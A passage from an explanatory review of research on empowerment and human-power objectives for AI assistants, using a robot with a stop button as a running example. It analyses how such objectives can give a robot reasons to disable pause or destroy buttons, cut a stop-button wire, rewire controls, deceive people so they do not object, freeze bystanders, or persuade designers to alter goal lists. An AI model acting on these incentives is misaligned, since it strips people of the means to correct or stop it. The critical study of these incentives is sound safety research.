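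In a double-blind study, 18 programmers worked for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. The baseline was the same language model without the extra training, limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion.

| Measure | Empower | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
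| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

All the differences that Ellis and colleagues tested were statistically significant except the one in relevance. The study is good evidence that people preferred an assistant that interrupted less, but weaker evidence that the empowerment objective was responsible, because a simpler method might also have produced fewer and shorter suggestions. However, Ellis and colleagues also found that Empower helped a simulated programmer solve more problems than baselines trained on short completions did.

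Participants declined or ignored more than nine in ten suggestions from either assistant. Unwanted suggestions do little harm in a code editor, because nothing happens until the programmer accepts one. Ellis and colleagues also suggest applying the method to assistants that take an action automatically when the human would predictably have taken it, which could remove the human's chance to refuse. In their simulations, the threshold was a probability of about 80 per cent. A robot with the same threshold that was 90 per cent sure the woman would let it into C could treat her permission as given and go in without waiting, so that a predictable lack of objection would count as consent.

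### When helping one person disempowers another

Each of these methods helps one person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) examines how an assistant that serves one person, the *user*, affects another person in the same space, the *bystander*. For example, an assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms for one manager makes it harder for everybody else to arrange their work.

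*Bystander disempowerment* is the difference

D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant),

where J is the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over time with later steps counting for less. The assistant disempowers the bystander if D is positive. The reference in their experiments is an assistant that acts at random.

Their main theorem concerns *trade-off actions*, which raise the user's present and future empowerment and lower the bystander's. Let δ be the least that each such action costs the bystander, and let η measure how much more often the trained assistant chooses these actions than the reference does. If everything else the assistant changes gives the bystander at most ε in return, she loses overall whenever

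ηδ > ε.

For example, if η is 4, δ is 0.5 bits and ε is 1.5 bits, she loses at least 0.5 bits. The theorem does little more than compare the limits it assumes on losses and gains. It doesn't predict how often an assistant will choose trade-off actions, so the experiments have to show that.

Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated worlds on 5-by-5 grids with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander walk to goals that reappear elsewhere once reached, while an assistant learns to help the user. They generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of capability and trained assistants with two objectives. The table shows how often the assistant disempowered the bystander.

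| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The rates range from 27 to 96 per cent. The two objectives differed significantly at the two higher levels of capability but not at the two lower ones. Greater capability sometimes reduced harm. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander less often once it could move any box, perhaps because it had more ways to help without getting in her way.

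The power to freeze the bystander had the most striking effect. Yang and colleagues suggest that a goal-pursuing assistant freezes her because it treats her movements as noise that interferes with the user. The other assistant calculates the user's empowerment on the assumption that the bystander moves at random, so it has less reason to stop her.

The middling rates should be treated with some caution because the definition counts any loss, however small. If the experiments applied it as written, chance variation alone could produce a loss in about half the layouts even if the assistant made no difference on average. The 96 per cent figure is much harder to explain by chance.

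Whether the assistant counts as disempowering the bystander also depends on the baseline. In one layout, a box traps the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant never moves it. This counts as disempowerment because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have freed her. It would not count as disempowerment under the inaction baseline that some side-effect penalties use.

### Bystanders who never learn to resist

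In another layout, the bystander repeatedly tries to reach her goal while the assistant stands on it. This is the closest the experiments come to resistance, but the bystanders follow fixed policies. They plan paths to their goals with a standard algorithm and never learn to avoid the assistant, block it or retaliate.

Yang and colleagues say that real people may adapt after being disempowered repeatedly. They keep the human policies fixed to isolate the effect of the assistant's learning and to show that disempowerment can arise even in a very simple setting. They leave for future work the question of whether the problem persists once bystanders adapt. That is a reasonable first step, but it means the 96 per cent figure describes people who put up with being frozen indefinitely.

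The definition would also fail to capture a determined person's objection. Suppose the robot works for a colleague who wants boxes in C, and the woman who objects is a bystander who always presses her button. Her effective empowerment is 0 both before and after the robot cuts the wire, so D is 0.

The experiments avoid this problem because Yang and colleagues' algorithm departs from their definition by assuming that everyone chooses actions uniformly at random. For a robot already on its way to C, this would give the woman 1 bit with a working button and 0 with a dead one, however she normally behaves. But the algorithm also replaces the assistant's learned behaviour with random moves. It therefore measures the influence the bystander would have in the situations the assistant creates, and can miss an assistant that is ready to block her next attempt.

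The published methods use several different quantities under similar names. Salge and Polani define empowerment as a maximum. Du and colleagues do too, but they estimate it by sampling possible trajectories, and Yang and colleagues describe Du and colleagues' measure as effective empowerment. Only Myers and colleagues and Ellis and colleagues train assistants on quantities that depend on the human's habitual behaviour, so the determined-opponent problem applies most directly to their objectives.

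Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased her empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. The researchers gave both people equal weight and note that there is no obvious way to decide whom to prioritise. An assistant maximising the sum could still cut the bystander's wire if that gave the user more than 1 extra bit of empowerment.

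### Changing what she wants or what she sees

On the fourth question, neither ordinary nor effective empowerment distinguishes the misled woman from the content one. Both women have 1 bit of ordinary empowerment, because they could still press the button, and 0 bits of effective empowerment, because they don't press it.

The ordinary measure can detect one kind of concealment. Salge and Polani measure the effect of a person's actions on what she can perceive. If the robot prevented the woman from finding out whether the boxes ended in C, her empowerment would fall from 1 bit to 0 even though the button still worked. A robot that maximised her empowerment would therefore have a reason to let her see the results. But the robot could cut the wire and install a screen that showed it stopping whenever she pressed the button. Her actions would still change what she saw, so her empowerment would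 stay at 1 bit even though the boxes went into C every time.

Measuring the boxes' real location would expose the false screen, but it would remove the penalty for hiding the result. It also wouldn't help if the robot lied about what was in the boxes. The woman would have a working button and 1 bit of empowerment whether the robot lied to her or argued honestly, so a robot that also earned a reward for boxes in C would have reason to use whichever was more likely to stop her from pressing the button.

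## Measuring human power by the goals people could reach

Empowerment measures how much a person can influence events, but someone with great influence may still be unable to get what she wants. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, instead measure how reliably a person could reach each of many goals she might have. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a revised version of this *goal-attainment power* from axioms and propose it as the objective for a robot that works among many people.

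### From chances to bits

A goal here is a set of states that would give the person what she wants. For each goal g, the modeller calculates the chance that she would reach it if she pursued it. This chance, c_g, is 1 if the present state already satisfies the goal. Otherwise it is γ times the expected value of c_g at the next step, where γ discounts for delay, and it is 0 if everything ends before she gets there. The human model supplies her behaviour for each goal, including her mistakes and habits. Her power in state s is then

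I(s) = log₂ Σ_g c_g(s)^ζ.

If she can choose any one of k goals and be certain of reaching it, her power is log₂ k bits.

The robot forms no beliefs about which goal she actually has. Heitzig and Potham designed it this way because people's goals change, the same behaviour can fit different goals, and predictions about them are always uncertain.

The axioms determine the shape of the formula. If the goals' labels don't matter, and a comparison between two situations doesn't depend on goals that are equally attainable in both, the score must be a function of a sum over goals. If multiplying every goal's chance of being reached by the same factor never reverses a comparison, each chance c must enter the sum as c^ζ. If a person's power over two unrelated parts of her life equals her power over one plus her power over the other, the function applied to the sum over goals must be a logarithm.

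A further axiom, that reliable options give more power than unreliable ones, requires the exponent ζ to be above 1. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has a sum of 2. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses can try for four outcomes, each with a chance of 1/2. If ζ were 1, her sum would also be 2. With ζ = 2, it is 4 × 1/4 = 1, so she has 0 bits instead of 1. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2, partly because it makes the scale symmetrical. A person who can choose any of k outcomes has log₂ k bits, and if chance picks one of the k whatever she does, she has −log₂ k.

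### The stop button again

Suppose the robot is heading for room C, and the woman's two possible goals are boxes in C and a stopped robot, S. The scores below use ζ = 2 and no discounting. (They are illustrative, like the other figures for this example.)

| Situation | Chance of C if she wants C | Chance of S if she wants S | Her power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button works; she is content, opposed or misled | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |
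| Button works; she errs 20% of the time | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.36 bits |
| Button works; she is too frightened to press it | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Wire cut | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Room C locked | 0 | 1 | 0 bits |

In the second row, the sum is 2 × 0.8² = 1.28, and log₂ 1.28 is 0.36. The 2026 version also requires the present state to satisfy at least one goal, which would add 1 to the sum in every row and keep her score from falling below zero. The table leaves this requirement out, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do, but including it wouldn't change the order of the rows.

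The woman's opposition doesn't affect her score, because the formula covers both goals and treats them alike. For the same reason, cutting the wire lowers her score by a full bit whichever goal she has. Her predictability doesn't matter either. A determined opponent who always presses the button had no effective empowerment, but she has 1 bit on this measure because the modeller also considers what she would do if she wanted the boxes in C.

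The frightened woman has a working button, but the human model predicts that she wouldn't press it even if she wanted the robot to stop, so the button adds nothing to her power. This treatment is more realistic than counting every button as a choice. It also gives the robot a reason to make the button safe for her to press, which would raise her score by 1 bit. But until then, the robot could cut the button's wire without lowering her score.

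If the woman errs more than about 29 per cent of the time, having the button puts her power below zero, and the robot could raise it to zero by cutting the wire. She would then be certain to get boxes in C if she wanted them, instead of having an unreliable chance at either outcome.

The robot can usually do better by asking again. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that acts only after a person has repeated her command, and starts over if her answers conflict. If she errs a fifth of the time, she gives the right answer twice in 64 per cent of rounds and the wrong one twice in 4 per cent. Her chance of getting what she wants is therefore 0.64/0.68, or 94 per cent, and her power rises from 0.36 to 0.83 bits. Even at an error rate of 30 per cent, one confirmation would give her 0.51 bits, so cutting the wire would not be the best choice. These results depend on the robot standing still while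 it waits for her answer.

### When the objector is somebody else

To combine the scores of several people, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ·I_h),

where I_h is the power of person h and ξ, which is above zero, sets how strongly the robot dislikes inequality. A person's term in the sum grows quickly as she loses power and shrinks towards nothing as she gains it. Making powerful people even more powerful therefore improves P very little.

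This gives the woman some protection against being outnumbered. Heitzig and Potham prove that if everyone starts with 1 bit and k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gain for k other people can make up for one person's fall to 0 bits. With ξ at 1, this protects her against one colleague, but two could outweigh her loss if each rose above 2 bits. With ξ at 2, even three could not outweigh it. Protecting her against a million people would require a ξ of about 20. In *Be Considerate*, by contrast, adding up people's values let two colleagues with modest gains outweigh her. Heitzig and Potham accept that such strong aversion to inequality may look extreme, and they connect it with minimal individual rights.

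Her opposition does affect other people's scores, but only by changing their odds of success. Suppose a colleague can send the robot to C or call it off, and the woman can press her button. The modeller calculates his power by averaging her behaviour over all the goals she might have. If her two goals are equally likely, she stops the robot half the time when he wants boxes in C. He can always get S by calling the robot off, so his power is log₂(0.25 + 1) = 0.32 bits. His score would be the same if he faced a lock that jammed half the time, or if the woman in fact agreed with him completely.

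The robot could raise this colleague's power to 1 bit by cutting the wire to the woman's button. She also starts with 0.32 bits, since she can always get S and gets C half the time. Without the button, she would get the outcome she wanted only half the time, so her power would fall to −1 bit. With ξ at 1, P would drop from −0.68 to −1.32, so the robot would leave the wire alone.

The measure therefore distinguishes a resisting woman from a locked door only in her own score, where her button adds one bit and the lock adds nothing. Her colleague's score is the same in both cases. As with ordinary empowerment, someone also has to tell the robot who counts as human. P does not record whether two people want incompatible things, or whether one of them has prevailed. Heitzig and Potham leave for future research people's ability to affect each other's power.

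### Pausing and destroying the robot

A robot that maximises human power over time also has to predict what people will do, because their actions affect how much power they will have later. In these predictions, a person's tendency to object can count against her.

Heitzig and Potham study one person who can reach more goals with a robot's help than without it. The robot can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses or restarts it and one that permanently destroys it. Each working button adds 1 bit to her power because it gives her another choice. But she loses the robot's help while it is paused, and if she destroys it, she permanently loses both its help and the buttons. The robot expects her to pause it with probability p and to destroy it with probability q at each step.

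For most values, the robot disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working. It also disables the pause button if pausing or destruction is too likely, or if its help matters too much. In one example, the person's power is 100 with the robot's help and 90 without it. If q isn't negligible, the robot leaves the pause button working only when it expects her to pause it in fewer than about one step in eleven.

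The robot enables the destroy button only under narrow conditions. Suppose that, in the 2025 version, a person can reach 100 goals with the robot's help, and the chances of pausing and destruction are both 1 per cent per step. The robot then disables the destroy button, no matter how little its help adds. If the chance of destruction is only 0.1 per cent per step, the robot enables the button, but only if the person could reach at least about 92 of the 100 goals without its help.

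These thresholds come from formulas that treat power as a count of goals, although the 2026 paper measures it in bits. With power in bits and moderate aversion to inequality, the robot prefers a working pause button to no buttons when

γp(2^d − 1) < 1,

where d is the number of bits its help adds. (This is a recalculation with ξ·η = 1, where η is the robot's aversion to uneven power over time.) With γ at 0.99, the limits are:

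| What the robot's help adds | It disables the pause button if it expects a pause in more than |
|---|---|
| 1 bit | It never does |
| 2 bits | 34% of steps |
| 3 bits | 14% of steps |
| 5 bits | 3% of steps |
| 10 bits | 0.1% of steps |

Suppose the robot's help is worth 3 bits to each of two women, and each has a button that pauses it. The woman it expects to pause it in 10 per cent of steps keeps her button, while the one it expects to pause it in 20 per cent loses hers. The person more likely to resist therefore has less means to do so. The expected pause rate above which a person loses her button falls quickly as the robot becomes more useful.

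This happens because the formula counts a pause as a loss of power, not a use of it. If the woman pauses the robot because she would rather work without it, her score falls just as it would if the robot had broken down.

The result takes p as given. In the 2025 version, the robot predicts behaviour by drawing people's goals at random, so it would treat the two women alike unless its model gave them different habits. But a robot with an accurate model of how often each person presses the button would have this information.

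Heitzig and Potham list the refusal to be paused or destroyed among the possibly less desirable effects of their objective. They argue that these effects occur only when they increase total human power as the objective measures it, so they aren't clearly undesirable. This is convincing in some cases. For example, a robot that runs the ventilators on a hospital ward should probably not let every visitor pause it. The 2025 version also discusses a pill that would put a person into a permanent coma. Under its assumptions, the robot hands over the pill only if the chance that the person takes it is below about one in a million per step, and few people would want a higher limit.

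The defence is weaker when the robot's measurements are wrong, because a robot that overestimates the value of its own help will be more inclined to disable the button. Heitzig and Potham warn that a robot might adopt a convenient but inaccurate model of human behaviour, and they call for independent attempts to break their approach. They also propose that the robot plan as if it might someday become corrupted and start to minimise human power. That could give the robot a stronger reason to keep both buttons working, but their analysis of the buttons doesn't include this possibility of corruption.

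### A chain from attainment to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect goal-attainment power to empowerment through a third quantity, *goal revelation*. This is the mutual information between a person's goal and what then happens, or how much an observer could learn about her goal by watching events unfold. They prove that

floor from goal-attainment power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from her actual actions ≤ empowerment.

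Empowerment is the maximum information the person's actions could carry, so her actual actions can't carry more. Her goal affects the world only through her actions, so events can't reveal more about the goal than those actions convey. If an observer always guesses that she wanted the goal she reached, the guess is right at least as often as she succeeds. Fano's inequality converts this success rate into a minimum amount of information that events reveal about her goal. The argument assumes that all the goals are equally likely and that no course of events satisfies two of them.

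With two goals and a score I of at least 0, the floor is 1 − H(1 − 2^I/2), where H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x). For the woman who makes mistakes a fifth of the time, the four quantities are 0.06, 0.28, 1 and 1 bit. Her presses have their full effect on the robot, but some are mistakes, so an observer learns only 0.28 bits about what she wanted.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also show that events can fail to reveal people's goals either because people with different goals behave the same way or because their different behavior doesn't affect what happens. Suppose an observer sees only where the robot goes. If the woman is too frightened to press, the observer learns nothing about her goal because she behaves the same whether she is opposed or content. The observer also learns nothing if the robot has cut the wire, because pressing no longer changes where the robot goes. Revelation is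 0 in both cases, but splitting the missing bit by its cause separates silent opposition from ineffective resistance.

The order of the four quantities held in all 50,000 situations that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated. But the same situation came out best on both empowerment and revelation only 58 per cent of the time, and on both revelation and the floor only 42 per cent. The simulations left out two features that can make the measures disagree completely: influence over things nobody cares about, and controls that produce the wrong results.

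### A lamp panel and a reversed button

Suppose the robot, on its way to C, can connect only one device for the woman, either her stop button or a panel that sets the corridor lamps to any of eight patterns. The panel gives her 3 bits of empowerment and the button gives her 1, so a robot that maximised her empowerment would connect the panel rather than the button. If her possible goals are to have boxes in C and to have the robot stopped, her goal-attainment power is 1 bit with the button and 0 with the panel.

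Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this gap can grow without limit. In one of their examples, a person has three steps and might want to enter any of four rooms. Seven switches are also present, but they don't matter to any of her goals. If the robot blocks the rooms and lets the switches work, she can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits of empowerment. If it opens the rooms and freezes the switches, only 13 courses of events are possible, or 3.7 bits, although she can now reach every goal she might have.

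Now suppose the robot rewires the stop button so that pressing it sends the boxes to C and leaving it alone stops the robot. The woman doesn't know this, so if she wants the robot to stop, she presses the button and the boxes go to C. If she wants the boxes in C, she leaves the button alone and the robot stops.

| Button | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance that she gets what she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
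| Works normally | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |
| Reversed | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Dead | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 if she wants C, 0 if she wants S |

Her actions still determine the outcome, so she keeps her full bit of empowerment. An observer who knew about the rewiring could still work out what she wanted, so revelation also stays at 1 bit. But she never gets what she wants, so her goal-attainment power is log₂ 0, or minus infinity. By this measure the reversed button is worse than a dead one, which gives her what she wants if she wants boxes in C.

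This result depends on the human model. If the woman found out about the rewiring, she would press whenever she wanted the boxes in C, and her power would return to 1 bit. A modeller who wrongly assumed she already knew would miss the problem. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees apply to real people only as far as the human model is accurate.

To monitor systems already in use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose comparing how often people reach the goal they are pursuing with how often they would reach it by chance. For the woman who errs a fifth of the time, these rates are 80 and 50 per cent, which again gives 0.28 bits of revelation. For the reversed button they are 0 and 50 per cent, which gives 1 bit, so whoever monitors the system must also check whether people do better or worse than chance. Goal-attainment power does not include people's actual wishes, but this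 comparison requires logs of what each person was trying to do. Those logs could show that people who tried to stop the robot never succeeded. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn against using the comparison as a training signal, because a system rewarded on its own measurements will corrupt them.

### Which goals count

The stop button scored higher than the lamps on goal-attainment power only because nobody had listed lamp patterns among the woman's goals. Such lists are easy to distort because, as Heitzig and Potham point out, a designer might split one goal into many variations and leave another as a single broad goal. In an appendix, they suggest avoiding the problem by treating every possible state of the world as a goal.

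The lamps count again if each end state specifies both where the robot ends up and which lamp pattern is showing. With the button connected and the lamps frozen, the woman can choose between two end states, so she has 1 bit of goal-attainment power. With the panel connected and the button dead, she can choose among eight, so she has 3 bits. Goal-attainment power, like empowerment, is now 2 bits higher with the panel.

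Allowing for human error doesn't change this. Suppose the woman is nine times as likely to choose the option she wants as any particular other option. She gets the right result 9 times in 10 with the button and 9 times in 16 with the panel, so her power is 0.70 bits with the button and 1.34 with the panel. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives eight as the best number of options for someone this accurate.

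Giving some goals more weight can restore the button's advantage, an idea that Heitzig and Potham consider in another example. Suppose boxes in C and a stopped robot each have a weight of 1, and each lamp pattern has a smaller weight w. The button then gives a sum of 2 + w, because the frozen lamps still show one pattern, and the panel gives 1 + 8w. The button has the higher sum if w is below 1/7. This result seems sensible, but it depends on the designer's decision that stopping the robot matters more than the lamps.

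Heitzig and Potham hope to get lists of typical human goals from language models, which wouldn't require data about any particular person. They also suggest that a robot could gradually learn which goals a person is likely to have and weight them accordingly. This would make the robot more useful, but it would weaken the protection for a contented woman. If the robot were 95 per cent sure that she wanted boxes in C, cutting her wire would lower her score by only 0.07 bits instead of 1.

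Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that a robot maximising this objective can game the choice of goals. If it can influence the list of goals, it could persuade its designers that lamp patterns are an important part of human freedom, and then it wouldn't have to cut the wire openly.

### Leading her not to object

The misled woman and the content one both have 1 bit, because either would press a working button if she wanted the robot to stop. Changing her goal doesn't change her present score, but it can change the robot's forecast of how often she will pause it. If the robot's help is worth 3 bits and it expects her to pause it in 10 per cent of steps, reducing that to zero would raise its long-run score by about 0.76 bits (under the same assumptions as the table of limits on pausing). An honest argument and a lie that achieved this would raise the score equally, provided that she would still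 press the button if she ever wanted to.

Some deception about how to reach a goal does lower a person's measured power. If the robot told the woman that it was heading for room A when it was heading for C, she would see no reason to press the button, even if she wanted to keep the boxes out of C. Her chance of S would then fall to 0, and her power from 1 bit to 0. Heitzig and Potham argue that their robot would generally make binding commitments about how it will respond to people, because people can pursue their goals better when they know what the robot will do.

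False beliefs about other people can have the opposite effect. In an example from the 2025 version, two people each decide whether to cooperate. If each correctly predicts what the other will do, one cooperates and the other doesn't, and their chances of reaching their goals are 1/3 and 1. If the robot makes each of them wrongly believe that the other won't cooperate, both find it best to cooperate, and each has a chance of 3/4. The robot's objective ranks this more equal result higher, so the robot has a reason to deceive them. Heitzig and Potham suggest discouraging this with a penalty on the gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot's model predicts.

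Their example could extend to resistance, because people often resist only when they expect others to join them. If a robot calculated that a joint attempt to pause it would reduce human power, it could have the same kind of reason to let each person think nobody else objected.
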